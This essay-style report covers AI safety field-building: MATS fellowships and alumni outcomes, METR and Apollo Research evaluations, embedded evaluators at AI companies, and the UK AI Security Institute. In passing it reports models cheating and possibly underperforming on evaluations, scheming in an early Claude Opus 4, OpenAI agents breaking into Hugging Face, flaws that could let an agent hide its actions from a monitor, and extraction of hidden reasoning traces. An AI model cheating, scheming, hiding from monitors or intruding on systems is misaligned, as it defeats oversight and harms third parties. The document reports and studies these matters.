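Staying quiet has a drawback. In *AI coordination needs clear wins* (2022), the alignment researcher Evan Hubinger argued that the community had invested heavily in its ability to get the big AI companies to cooperate but had few major successes to show for it. He did not conclude that the effort had failed, since there might not yet have been much to coordinate on, but he worried that a lack of clear wins would make cooperation harder to get later.

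Hubinger based this on research into political capital, the influence a leader can use to get things done. Hubinger says the research found that a US president who wins one vote in Congress gains public approval and becomes more likely to win later votes, rather than using up influence, because people want to work with someone who succeeds.

If this also holds for AI, undramatic successes are worth less than visible ones that are equally useful. A routine test that prevents an accident is valuable, but it does little to persuade a company's leaders that the community gets results. Even if critics have overlooked good work, defenders would have to admit that its low profile was a weakness in the strategy. The evidence from presidents may not fully apply to AI, however, because a president's victories are public by nature, while an adviser who quietly helps a company may earn the trust of the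 few people whose cooperation matters.

FEMA's Project Impact offers some support for Hubinger's view. It involved local businesses and community leaders, which made the preparations easier to see. Between 1996 and 2000, the Democrats' vote share changed 1.9 points more favorably in participating counties than in others. Healy and Malhotra treat this as only suggestive, because the counties may have differed in other ways.

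A community that took Hubinger's advice would also have to avoid choosing projects because they look good. A joint statement by several AI companies makes news when they sign it, even if none of them changes its plans. Publicity can also harm a project if being associated with effective altruism would reduce its political support. The safest results to publicize are ones that already exist and that outsiders can check, such as a fault that a developer fixed after testing revealed it.

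## Research training programmes

MATS is one of the largest training programmes for AI safety researchers. It pairs newcomers to the field with experienced researchers for 12 weeks in Berkeley or London. The name stands for Machine Alignment, Transparency & Security, formerly ML Alignment & Theory Scholars.

Stanford students started MATS in December 2021, about a year before ChatGPT's release, while studying for their degrees. The fifth cohort, in the winter of 2023–24, had 63 fellows and 20 mentors. The tenth, in summer 2026, had about 120 fellows and 100 mentors. MATS also moved to three cohorts a year in 2026. By September 2026, 631 people had taken part, according to MATS's *Advance your career in AI alignment & security*.

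### How MATS works

About 2,200 people applied for the summer 2026 cohort, according to MATS (2026). A language model screened out those who clearly fell short and then scored the others. For applicants who wanted to run machine-learning experiments, research skills made up 50% of the score, technical skills 35% and soft skills 15%. About 600 people then applied to individual mentors, who ranked them. MATS made about 120 offers, or one for every 18 initial applicants.

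Most MATS fellows work on their own research project, which they plan with their mentor in the first few weeks. A research manager checks on their progress and helps when a project stalls. Fellows submit a research plan and later present a poster at a symposium. MATS provides housing, meals and computing power, and fellows who start in January 2027 will also receive $6,400 a month. In a 2024 survey, 30% of the alumni who responded said they would have come without a stipend.

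After the 12 weeks, fellows can apply for 6 to 12 more months of funded research. Acceptance depends on the mentor's support and on reviewers who assess the fellow's work without knowing whose it is. About three-quarters of fellows continue, so the extension makes up about 60% of the average fellow's time at MATS.

Other programmes take people at earlier stages. BlueDot Impact runs introductory courses online. ARENA, the Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator, is a London bootcamp that teaches machine-learning engineering. AI Safety Camp participants work on research projects in small teams, online and part-time. *How to properly reject AI safety fellowship applicants*, a forum post, places ARENA and AI Safety Camp one stage below MATS, though its author says the ranking is partly based on impression.

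### The multiplier argument

Funders support these programmes largely because of the multiplier argument, which a grantmaker at Coefficient Giving sets out in *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* (2026). A researcher could spend a short time on research, or use it to persuade an equally talented friend to spend the rest of their career on AI safety. If the friend agrees, the researcher has almost doubled their own lifetime contribution.

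In symbols, recruiting is worth more than research if

*p* × *q* × *L* > *t*

where *p* is how much the recruiter raises the chance that someone joins the field, *q* is how productive that person is compared with the recruiter, *L* is how many years they will work in the field, and *t* is how many years the recruiter gives up. A recruiter who spends one year making an equally able person 10% more likely to start a 30-year career gains three expected years of work for the one they gave up.

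The argument is weaker if *L* is small. One commenter on the post expected about half the people who start in the coming year would never catch up with AI systems in research ability. If new recruits had only five useful years, the same recruiter would lose a year and gain only half a year. The grantmaker replied that many people, including some university students, do useful work within a year of getting involved. Another commenter thought research was the wrong thing to count, because most of the benefit comes from helping other people understand the risks.

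*q* also varies a lot. 80,000 Hours points out that the best performers are far more productive than their peers, so finding one is very valuable. For the same reason, much is lost when an outstanding researcher gives up research to train average ones.

The grantmaker's evidence is mostly about *p*. The grantmaker has an interest in the answer because their team gave away more than $150 million in 2025 and funds both MATS and BlueDot.

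### Where MATS alumni work

In 2024, MATS surveyed alumni of its first four programmes, and 72 people (46%) replied. Of these, 78% were working on alignment (49% in jobs or internships and 29% doing independent research). Since starting MATS, 68% had published alignment research, most often as a post on LessWrong.

Fewer than half of the alumni replied, and people who had left the field had less reason to. The response rate implies that there were about 157 alumni. The true share working on alignment was between 36%, if none of those who didn't reply were, and 90%, if all of them were.

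Later counts suggest the true figure was nearer the top of that range. In 2025 MATS said that 80% of people who had finished before that year worked in AI safety or security. In 2026 it gave 75% for everyone who had finished before 2026. MATS does not explain how it arrived at either figure, but *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?*, an outsider's review of more than 600 profiles from nine fellowships, reports a similar result. The review did not rely on survey responses, though it included some people who were still on a fellowship.

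| Count | People covered | Share working in AI safety |
|---|---|---|
| MATS survey, 2024 | 72 alumni of the first four programmes | 78% |
| MATS, 2025 | Alumni from before 2025 | 80% |
| MATS, 2026 | Alumni from before 2026 | 75% |
| *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?* | More than 600 people from nine fellowships | About 80% |

"Working in AI safety" covers very different situations. MATS reported that 61% of the fellows who took its extension in spring 2024 were working full-time on AI safety within five months. Only 6% had jobs at technical safety organisations, while 33% were doing independent research, 22% were studying for a PhD, and 17% had not found employment.

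MATS surveyed its alumni again in the third quarter of 2025 and received 123 replies. The published analysis names no author, but it uses MATS's internal records and recommends changes to the next selection round, so someone at MATS or working for it probably wrote it. It warns that engaged and successful alumni were more likely to respond, and treats the results as an upper bound on the programme's effect.

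Its employment figures are too inconsistent to use. The table puts 83% to 100% of each cohort at AI safety organisations, while the text beside it gives 50% to 80% or more. The alumni's explanations of how MATS helped them are more informative. They mentioned better research or technical skills 32 times, a stronger CV 30 times, professional connections 24 times and a reference from a mentor 21 times.

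These benefits don't all help the field equally. Someone who becomes a better researcher adds to what the field can do, but a stronger CV may only help one good candidate get a job ahead of another. In that case, the field gains little unless employers also make better choices.

### Papers and changed decisions

The alumni figures are mostly evidence that MATS produces researchers and papers, that employers hire the researchers, and that other academics cite the papers. In January 2026 MATS counted more than 160 papers with 7,800 citations. By September it counted more than 220 publications with over 19,000 citations. Citations rarely rise that fast, so MATS may have changed how it counts them.

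There is less evidence that these papers changed anyone's decisions. One recent example is *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* (2026), which MATS features on its website. AI companies hide their models' step-by-step reasoning by sending it to customers in encrypted blocks. The researchers found that a weaker model from the same company could be made to print a block's reasoning in plain text. They recovered 182 credentials, such as passwords, from blocks that people had posted publicly. They told the companies before publishing and proposed fixes. The paper's summary does not report whether any company closed the gap, which would be a changed decision, or whether doing so stopped thefts, which would be reduced harm.

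In 2024, MATS asked alumni whether it had changed their work. 78% said their publications "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without the programme. This is weak evidence, because someone who answers "possibly" is claiming very little. A few answers were negative. One person said they would probably not have gone into technical research without MATS, and was less than 70% sure that the change was for the better. Another said that MATS had made them feel out of place in the field and had reduced their involvement.

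### What people in the field say influenced them

Coefficient Giving's 2023 survey covered a different group, with 329 respondents who were working on global catastrophic risks or seemed likely to. When asked to name the four most important influences on their careers, without a list to choose from, 60% named at least one programme or organisation that Coefficient Giving's field-building team was funding.

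| Influence | Share who named it |
|---|---|
| University groups | 25% |
| 80,000 Hours | 20% |
| Effective altruism conferences | 12% |
| Eliezer Yudkowsky's writing | 11% |
| MATS | 2% |

Only six people named MATS, but the survey mainly captured influences from 2020 to 2022, when MATS had barely started. The result is therefore stronger evidence for field-building in general than for research fellowships.

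*The case for AI safety capacity-building work* gives several reasons for caution about the survey results. Coefficient Giving found respondents through its existing contacts, including organisations that do field-building themselves. Respondents also knew that Coefficient Giving was asking, which may have led them to think of programmes it funded. And the results are too old to show what influences people now.

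The survey also left out people who joined a university group or took a course and then did something else. If 1,000 students join a group and 20 later work in the field, all 20 might name the group as an important influence. The survey would include them but not the other 980, so it cannot show how likely a group is to change someone's career.

### The missing comparison with rejected applicants

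Self-selection is a more serious problem than non-response. People who apply to MATS already want to work on AI safety, and MATS selects the strongest of them. It also scores applicants on how closely their ranking of AI risks matches a reference list. Many of the people it accepts would have entered the field anyway, so a high share of alumni in safety jobs partly reflects good selection.

Such people can be persistent. Ryan Kidd, who now co-directs MATS, applied unsuccessfully to two research organisations before he joined the MATS pilot.

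The best evidence would come from following rejected applicants. If 60% of those who narrowly missed a place also went into AI safety, MATS could claim credit for about 15 of the 75 percentage points in its latest figure. It could also claim credit for getting people into the field sooner, because a rejected applicant who gets a job two years later has lost two years of work.

No programme seems to have published such a comparison. *Do AI safety talent programmes work?* reports an audit of 17 programmes, including MATS, BlueDot, ARENA and AI Safety Camp, by an evaluation specialist with no ties to them. None of the 17 had published a comparison group or a follow-up of rejected applicants.

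MATS could probably compare applicants just above and just below its admission cut-off. It put about 63 people on a waiting list for summer 2026, and they must have been close in quality to those who got in. Selection is also fairly noisy. MATS found that in three earlier cohorts, information from the applications explained only 8% to 34% of the variation in how mentors later rated fellows. A coding test predicted who would get in but not who would do well. This may be partly because the people who got in had similar scores, but it still suggests that luck matters near the cut-off. Later differences between the two groups would therefore reflect the programme's effect more than its selection of applicants.

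Such a study would be hard to interpret. About a quarter of the summer 2026 applicants had applied before, so some rejected applicants would later become fellows. Others would join a different programme. The comparison would then measure how much better MATS is than the next best option, which would help funders decide whether to support MATS but would provide little evidence about whether training programmes work at all.

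In September 2026 MATS advertised for an analyst to measure its effects. The advertisement, *Impact Analyst* (2026), says MATS directs tens of millions of dollars a year towards research and that its understanding of its own impact is "more qualitative than it should be". The analyst will estimate the difference MATS makes, rather than just counting what its alumni have done.

### From MATS to Apollo Research

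Marius Hobbhahn's career shows an effect that these employment figures don't measure. Someone gave him a copy of *Superintelligence* in his first week at university in 2015, and he went on to study machine learning so he could work on AI safety. In 2022 he began safety research on the side, with a grant from the Long-Term Future Fund. He then paused his PhD and joined the MATS cohort of winter 2022–23, with Evan Hubinger as his mentor.

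There he concluded that the biggest danger was deceptive alignment, in which an AI system only pretends to share its developers' goals. He thought nobody was building tests for it. He used his time at MATS to develop a research plan, run experiments and find people to work with. After the programme he founded Apollo Research, which tests AI models for this kind of deception.

Hobbhahn says that Apollo would not exist without MATS. On MATS's website, he explains that founders need to know and trust each other, and that fellows could watch each other work for months without committing to anything. An anonymous respondent to the 2024 alumni survey made the same claim about Apollo, but this may well have been Hobbhahn, so the response adds little evidence.

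Hobbhahn's claim is believable because he explains how MATS made the difference. A PhD student working alone on a grant would have found it harder to meet several people with similar plans and see how they worked. But Hobbhahn also credits the grant that let him start, the people who encouraged him, including Hubinger, and the philanthropists who provided Apollo's first money. If Apollo needed all of these, it is true of each that Apollo would not exist without it. Without Apollo, another group might have started similar tests a little later.

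Hobbhahn was already working on AI safety when he joined MATS, so he would probably have counted among the alumni in the field whether or not the programme had helped him. MATS seems to have changed what he did in the field. A count of alumni in safety jobs overstates the programme's effect on people who would have joined the field anyway and understates its effect on someone who founded an organisation.

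He is also an unusually successful example. MATS says that about 10% of its alumni have helped found organisations or research teams, more than 30 in all. Nobody has published a similar account of the rest, and some may have achieved little.

### Graduates who join AI developers

Critics worry that training programmes supply skilled staff to the companies racing to build more powerful AI. In the main figures of the 2024 survey, only one respondent, or 1.4%, reported working on capabilities, but MATS knew of three such people among the alumni it set out to cover. The other two replied too late to be counted, and including them would raise the share to 4.1%. According to their own job descriptions, which MATS published, one worked at Anthropic on pretraining, the stage that gives a model most of its abilities. Another combined pretraining with alignment there, and the third was at a start-up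 incubator.

A later, less favourable figure comes from a comment on *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*, in which someone from MATS wrote that its career data showed eight alumni in safety roles for every one in capabilities. The comment does not explain how MATS sorted the jobs or which alumni it included. If the ratio applies to the 75% of alumni who work in the field, about 9% of all alumni work on capabilities.

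The usual reply is that safety is a much smaller field than capabilities. Another commenter illustrated this with made-up numbers. Suppose there are 10,000 capabilities researchers and 1,000 safety researchers, and MATS adds 500 to each group. Safety grows by 50% and capabilities by only 5%, so the ratio of capabilities to safety researchers improves from 10:1 to 7:1. The person from MATS went further and guessed that one new safety researcher offsets about 100 new capabilities researchers, though 10 would not be an unreasonable guess either.

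With eight MATS graduates in safety for every one in capabilities, the programme would be harmful only if a typical capabilities graduate did more damage than eight safety graduates did good. That seems unlikely if the graduates are labelled correctly, but the labels are unreliable because alumni on the safety teams of AI companies generally described their own work as alignment. Richard Ngo's history of OpenAI is about researchers who would have described their work the same way while they helped to build more powerful models.

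Kidd accepts much of this. In *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community*, an interview on The Cognitive Revolution podcast, he said that "all safety work is capabilities work", because people want to use AI more once it does what they ask. He was undecided about whether RLHF, the technique that made chatbots follow instructions, had been good overall. He defends safety work by arguing that commercial pressure will lead someone to build very powerful AI anyway, so safe systems have to be good enough to compete. He also said that much useful research on how models work can be done with freely available models. Some graduates could therefore work elsewhere, though he thought that research on how to supervise stronger models needed more advanced systems.

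Another commenter proposed judging programmes by the incentives their graduates go on to face. A programme would count as good if it put people in jobs that reward helping others understand AI accurately, and bad if it sent them to places that reward building more powerful systems. By that standard, even a safety job at an AI company could count against MATS.

It would therefore help to know how many alumni work at AI companies in any role. When a reader asked in 2024, MATS said it was looking into where each of its alumni worked and would publish the results separately. The following year it said that more than 200 worked at organisations including Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, but that total also covered the UK's government institute and several non-profits.

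## Independent evaluation organisations

METR and Marius Hobbhahn's newer Apollo Research both came out of the AI safety community, and both test AI models that others have built. Developers also test their own models, but they want to sell them, so an outside evaluator may catch problems that the developers have missed or would rather not report.

### From ARC Evals to METR

METR began as ARC Evals, a team that Beth Barnes led at the Alignment Research Center (ARC). Barnes and ARC's founder, Paul Christiano, had both worked on alignment at OpenAI. Before OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it let the team test whether the model could copy itself to other computers and acquire money without human help. The team concluded that the versions it tried could not.

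The test set a precedent but gave the evaluators little power. METR later said it had worked under a non-disclosure agreement and without the access a proper evaluation would need. It also wanted to correct the impression that it oversaw AI companies and would warn the public about anything alarming. Forum readers disagreed about whether OpenAI would have held GPT-4 back if the team had objected. This was never tested, because the team had no reason to object.

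In September 2023 the team announced that it would leave ARC, and in December it renamed itself METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), according to METR's *Updates*. Its first large grant came through the Audacious Project, a funding initiative at the conference organiser TED. By August 2026 METR had raised about $71 million in commitments in six months, more than twice what Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI in 2017.

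METR takes no money from AI companies and no donations from employees of the leading ones, though it uses a lot of free access to their models. Some of its funders, such as Longview Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, belong to the community or are close to it, while others, such as the Pew Charitable Trusts and the UK's AI Security Institute, are outside it. So although the community started METR, it is no longer METR's only supporter.

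Apollo Research followed in May 2023, with an office in London. *Announcing Apollo Research* (Hobbhahn, beren and colleagues, 2023) set out a plan to study both how models behave and what happens inside them. It described learning to detect deception in real models as the most important and most achievable step towards preventing deception. Open Philanthropy, the community's largest funder, paid much of the early cost, recommending $1,535,480 for Apollo in June 2023 and later adding $2,178,700.

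### How an outside evaluation works

A standard METR evaluation measures how difficult a task a model can complete on its own. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the main steps:

1. *Access.* The evaluators connect to the model. If the developer has not released it yet, they also set up controls on who can use it.
2. *Elicitation.* They try to bring out the model's full ability, because a poor set-up can make a capable model look weak. They add a scaffold, which is software that gives the model tools and lets it work through a task in many steps, and adjust it on a small set of practice tasks.
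3. *Testing.* The model attempts each task in a larger, separate set six times, which makes about 1,000 runs.
4. *Checking.* Software and staff look for runs in which the model cheated or ran out of its allowance of text. Several people then review the suspicious runs and correct the scores.
5. *Reporting.* METR publishes an estimate once the model is public and it trusts the result.

The runs should take about a day, but in practice the process takes at least one or two weeks, partly because tasks and equipment break.

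A model might also do badly on purpose. When METR tested GPT-5 in 2025, it used AI to check the model's reasoning for signs of this. According to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025*, deliberate underperformance was unlikely, but the review found many cases of cheating. METR was more confident that the results were not misleading because OpenAI had answered a checklist of questions, so its judgment depended partly on the developer's word.

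Apollo focuses more on what a model tends to do than on what it can do. Its researchers have tested whether OpenAI's training against scheming works, and whether models act differently when they recognise that they are being tested.

A developer can respond to an evaluator's report by fixing the model, adding safeguards or delaying release. It can also do nothing, because neither METR nor Apollo can block a release. Depending on the agreement, the developer may be able to remove confidential material from the report before publication.

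### METR's time horizon

METR is best known for a measure called the *time horizon*, which it introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). A model's 50% time horizon is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing.

To estimate it, METR pays professionals to do the tasks and records their times. It then fits a curve to the model's successes and failures. One way to write the curve is

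P(success) = 1 / (1 + (*t* / *h*)^*b*)

where *t* is the time a person needs, *h* is the model's 50% horizon and *b* is how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the fraction is one half.

GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes on METR's original tasks. If *b* were 1, a model with that horizon would have an 80% chance of completing a task that takes a person 34 minutes and a 20% chance of completing one that takes about 9 hours.

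These figures are averages over many tasks. Among tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest. The time horizon also does not measure how long the model works, since AI systems are usually several times faster than people on tasks they can do.

| Model | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|
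| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (February 2025) | About 50 minutes |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 2 hours 17 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | About 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview, early version (2026) | At least 16 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) | About one working week |

METR changed its set of tasks twice over this period, so the figures are not strictly comparable. When it added Mythos Preview in May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks. If a model can do nearly all the tasks, its estimated horizon depends on a few of the hardest ones, and a fault in one of them can change the estimate a lot.

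In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, whose full title also describes these capabilities as "getting harder to measure". The update includes much longer tasks and is the source of the figure for GPT-6 Astra. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) gives a doubling time of about 3.6 months, compared with about seven months in the original paper.

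The update also included tests of judgment, on which the models did worse. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that METR asked the models to design new evaluations and that its staff considered none of the results useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

Many people outside METR use the time horizon. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, called it "the best benchmark currently available for extrapolating to very capable AIs", as Transformer noted in *Against the METR graph*. Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* republishes the figures, and Fox, in *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress*, calls the chart a key reference for the International AI Safety Report. This is good evidence of uptake, but it doesn't show that the chart changed any company's or government's decisions.

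Some of these users may also read too much into the chart. Ramez Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that extrapolations from it greatly overestimate what AI can do in real research. He cites OpenAI's data on its own staff's use of AI. The length of real tasks that its models could handle at an 80% success rate grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the extrapolations predict.

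METR accepts part of this criticism. Its tasks are mostly in software, have clear instructions and can be scored automatically. It has found that AI systems do substantially worse when people judge the work as a whole. It also compares models with people new to a project, who take longer than experienced colleagues. The chart is therefore better evidence of how fast models are improving on well-defined tasks than of when they will replace researchers.

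### The inquiry into OpenAI's agents

Evaluators can also investigate incidents after they happen. In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cybersecurity test. METR and Redwood Research studied how the agents had reasoned and worked together, according to METR's *Featured Research*, and METR published the results on 26 August.

A test of ability could not have shown this, because it measures what a model can do, not what a group of agents did in a real incident. But the investigators had little time. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that two people from METR and one from another organisation initially spent two days at OpenAI's offices, and that later visits brought the total to six. They had so much material that they left a lot of the analysis to AI agents. One of the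 investigators, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote that these agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or missing important details. He also admitted that he and his colleagues lacked good ways to understand what many AI agents working together are doing and why.

The inquiry gave the public information that it would otherwise have had to get from OpenAI, but the findings are provisional. Its effect on policy is even less certain. METR's president testified to the US Senate about the incident in September, and both OpenAI and Anthropic promised outside evaluators more access that month. But Hugging Face had really been attacked, so the companies would have faced pressure even if METR had published nothing.

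### Findings that led to action

The clearest case of a developer acting on an evaluator's findings comes from the same summer. From 21 July to 11 August, METR and Redwood each sent a researcher to attack the system that OpenAI uses to monitor its own agents. They found several new weaknesses, including one that could have let an agent hide hundreds of its actions. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that OpenAI said it had patched all the weaknesses that affected its working safeguards, but the evaluators had not verified this. If OpenAI is right, the findings led it to fix its safeguards, although nobody knows whether an agent would have exploited the weaknesses.

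Other cases are smaller. In 2025 METR recommended changes to how OpenAI had tested gpt-oss, a pair of models that anyone can download, and published details of OpenAI's follow-up. In May 2026, after reviewing part of an Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) expected the company to revise the public version to reflect the review. Such a revision would help readers by making the report more accurate, but it would not make the model safer.

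Apollo came closer to influencing a release. According to Longterm Wiki, a machine-written reference site, Apollo recommended against releasing an early version of Claude Opus 4, and Anthropic then made changes that halved the model's rate of scheming. Anthropic released a later version. The company might well have made the same changes without Apollo, since developers keep training and testing a model until it is ready.

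There seems to be no documented case of a developer cancelling or postponing a public release because of something METR or Apollo found. It could have happened in private, as these organisations often work under confidentiality agreements, but defenders of the community cannot count undocumented cases as successes.

### The promise to let evaluators inside

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, committed the company to letting outside evaluators work inside it with much the same access as employees. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, promised to do the same.

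Anthropic acted first, announcing in October in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun to give a METR team employee-like access. Six METR researchers received company laptops, office space and internal tools, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. Anthropic cannot stop them from publishing. It can ask them to remove only a few kinds of information, such as customer data and details of how its models are built, and METR can tell readers what kind of material was removed.

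Anthropic also chose a less independent evaluator, the consulting firm Accenture. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* points out that Anthropic pays Accenture for the work and that the two companies already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators had argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess.

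METR's first major report from inside Anthropic, published on 5 November, concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though the true figure could be between 1.3 and 3 times. METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to Anthropic's use of AI in its own research, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

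Readers cannot check most of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The work began in August, before Amodei's promise, and Anthropic had the right to redact anything not already public. The report may therefore be a poor guide to how the more generous terms will work.

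OpenAI named four assessors on 16 November, in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Their tasks are narrower than Altman's promise suggested.

| Assessor | What it will examine | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to undermine their developers' control, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six people for four months; OpenAI approves which employees they can talk to |
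| METR | Bad behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns by trial and reward | One training run, which is less than METR had proposed |
| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks; Transluce cannot publish results about models that only OpenAI uses |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | The findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

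Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, complained that none of the assessors could read OpenAI's internal messages. OpenAI replied that this kind of work had no standard yet and that it expected to deepen the relationships over time, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). OpenAI added that assessors could ask to speak to employees who were not on the approved list.

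The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of assessors but thought OpenAI had broken Altman's promise. He noted that none of the four would check whether the company follows its own safety rules. He also quoted Mikita Balesni, a co-founder of Apollo who later joined OpenAI. Balesni said that in his last week there, he saw outside assessors bargaining over small improvements in access, and nobody could tell him why this was necessary after what Altman had said. Balesni is not a neutral witness, as OpenAI had just fired him, apparently in a dispute about sharing information with outside safety researchers.

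By the end of November, Anthropic had largely done what it promised for one evaluator, while OpenAI had begun short trials on tighter terms. Apollo at least has the right to explain publicly what it could not examine. *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (Apollo Research, 2026) describes this right as an essential part of the agreement.

### Whether evaluators can do harm

Critics object that evaluators cannot be independent if they need a developer's permission to work. An organisation that embarrasses a company may lose its access, and the company can steer it towards harmless questions. The risk is smaller for METR because it takes no payment from developers and can test some models without their help. In 2025 it evaluated models from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Qwen with no company involvement, according to METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*. But outsiders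 cannot study a company's unreleased models or training records without permission. Such reviews are now METR's most informative work, so the objection has become more important as the organisation has grown.

Another complaint is that nobody acts on evaluation results. Holly Elmore, who campaigns for a pause in AI development, argued in early 2025 that no scientific finding would replace advocacy. She said lawmakers know too little about AI to see what a test score implies, so scores have to come with policies and a way to enforce them. A defender replied that experts also need evaluations to understand what is going on.

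Events in 2026 gave both of them some support. METR's November report persuaded many readers that powerful AI would arrive sooner than they had thought, according to Mowshowitz in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, thought it showed that Anthropic had already crossed a threshold in its own safety policy. So experts did learn something from the work. But the Senate took evidence from METR's president after agents had attacked a real company, which suggests that politicians respond more readily to incidents than to measurements.

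The most serious criticism is that measuring AI speeds up its development. Richard Ngo thinks Barnes underestimates how much METR contributes to this acceleration. In his view, people who think hard about where AI is heading show everyone else what to build next. METR's chart could do this by showing developers which abilities matter, and it may also attract investors. A Google DeepMind engineer has described the chart as many people's introduction to the idea that AI will be a big deal.

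One reader replied to Ngo that AI companies no longer need the safety community to tell them that very powerful AI is possible. The companies also have many tests of their own, and METR keeps some of its tasks private, which makes it harder for developers to train models on those tasks. Ngo was not persuaded, because he thinks most researchers who now talk about such AI are following fashion and will be less inventive about how to build it.

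Nobody has measured how much METR's work speeds up AI, but the companies consider some of its findings sensitive. Anthropic said it redacted parts of the November report to remove information that could help other developers move faster. If that is true, publishing the details outsiders need to check METR's conclusions could also make the race more dangerous.

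## Government AI safety institutes

The British government's AI Security Institute was the first government body of its kind. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) reports that ten other countries have since set up similar ones, often with British help. Although the British institute is part of the state, it can test a company's unreleased models only if the company agrees, as is also true of METR and Apollo Research.

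### The British institute

In 2023 Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, met the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind at Downing Street. He recalled in The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) that the pace of progress had surprised even them. His government set up the Foundation Model Taskforce that year under Ian Hogarth, a technology investor. It became the Frontier AI Taskforce in September, "frontier" meaning the most advanced models, and in November Sunak announced at a summit at Bletchley Park that it would become the AI Safety Institute. After almost eight months of work, the institute wrote in a progress report that it had begun testing models before their release.

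Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, renamed the UK's AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025. According to the UK government's *Machinery of Government changes*, Andy Burnham, who became prime minister in July 2026, moved it from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology to the Cabinet Office, at the centre of government.

The AI Security Institute says it has a budget of £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff. DSIT (2026) set aside £240 million for it over the four years from April 2026, an average of £60 million a year. Apart from senior leaders, its staff earn at most £145,000, and many of them gave up multimillion-dollar pay at AI companies.

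The institute has no legal power to make companies share their models, and only new legislation could give it that power. It relies on voluntary agreements, and it is unclear how much access these provide. The institute claims privileged access to how companies develop their models, but The New York Times reports that its researchers do not learn how companies train the leading ones. Access may well differ between companies.

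In September 2026 the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from the British institute until American agencies had reviewed them. Access resumed after 17 days, according to Cavanaugh and Camilleri. Ministers never confirmed that the institute had lost access more widely. But the institute wrote that month that no organisation outside the US had access to Anthropic's Mythos 5.1, according to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*. In October Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, said the institute was testing the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. He also admitted that a country relying on others' technology has to be realistic about how long such arrangements will last.

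### The community's part in creating it

Some press coverage claimed that effective altruists had captured British AI policy, and the taskforce's early advisers, partners and recruits give this claim some support. Paul Christiano joined the advisory board, and Computer Weekly noted that he used to run OpenAI's work on aligning language models. The first partner organisations included ARC Evals, which later became METR, and the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit. David Krueger, an AI safety academic, joined the staff, according to techUK's *First Progress Report Towards Ambitions of the AI Safety Institute*.

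People with similar backgrounds still hold senior posts. Geoffrey Irving, whom Richard Ngo blames for pushing DeepMind towards language models, is the institute's chief scientist. Jade Leung, the chief technology officer, used to lead OpenAI's governance team and also became the prime minister's AI adviser under Keir Starmer.

The Frontier AI Taskforce also adopted the evaluators' main argument. It wrote in its first progress report that a neutral third party had to develop the tests, because AI companies might otherwise end up "marking their own homework". Sunak was still using the phrase in 2026.

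However, Christiano was one of seven board members, and security officials held more seats than the community did. techUK's *Frontier AI Taskforce* lists the director of GCHQ (Britain's intelligence and cyber agency), the deputy national security adviser and the chief scientific adviser for national security. The other three members were Yoshua Bengio, one of the world's best-known AI researchers; Matt Clifford, Sunak's representative in preparing the summit; and Helen Stokes-Lampard, a senior doctor. By the time of Hogarth's *Second progress report*, the taskforce had 11 partner organisations, which worked on biosecurity and cybersecurity, among other fields, as well as deceptive behaviour by AI.

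Ministers also had their own reasons to act. ChatGPT had made AI a major public issue a few months before the Downing Street meeting, and Sunak says the company heads told him that AI had profound implications for jobs and national security. Intelligence agencies already knew, without help from effective altruists, that cyberattacks and biological weapons were dangerous. Three prime ministers from two parties have since kept the institute, which would be surprising if its support had come mainly from one group of advisers.

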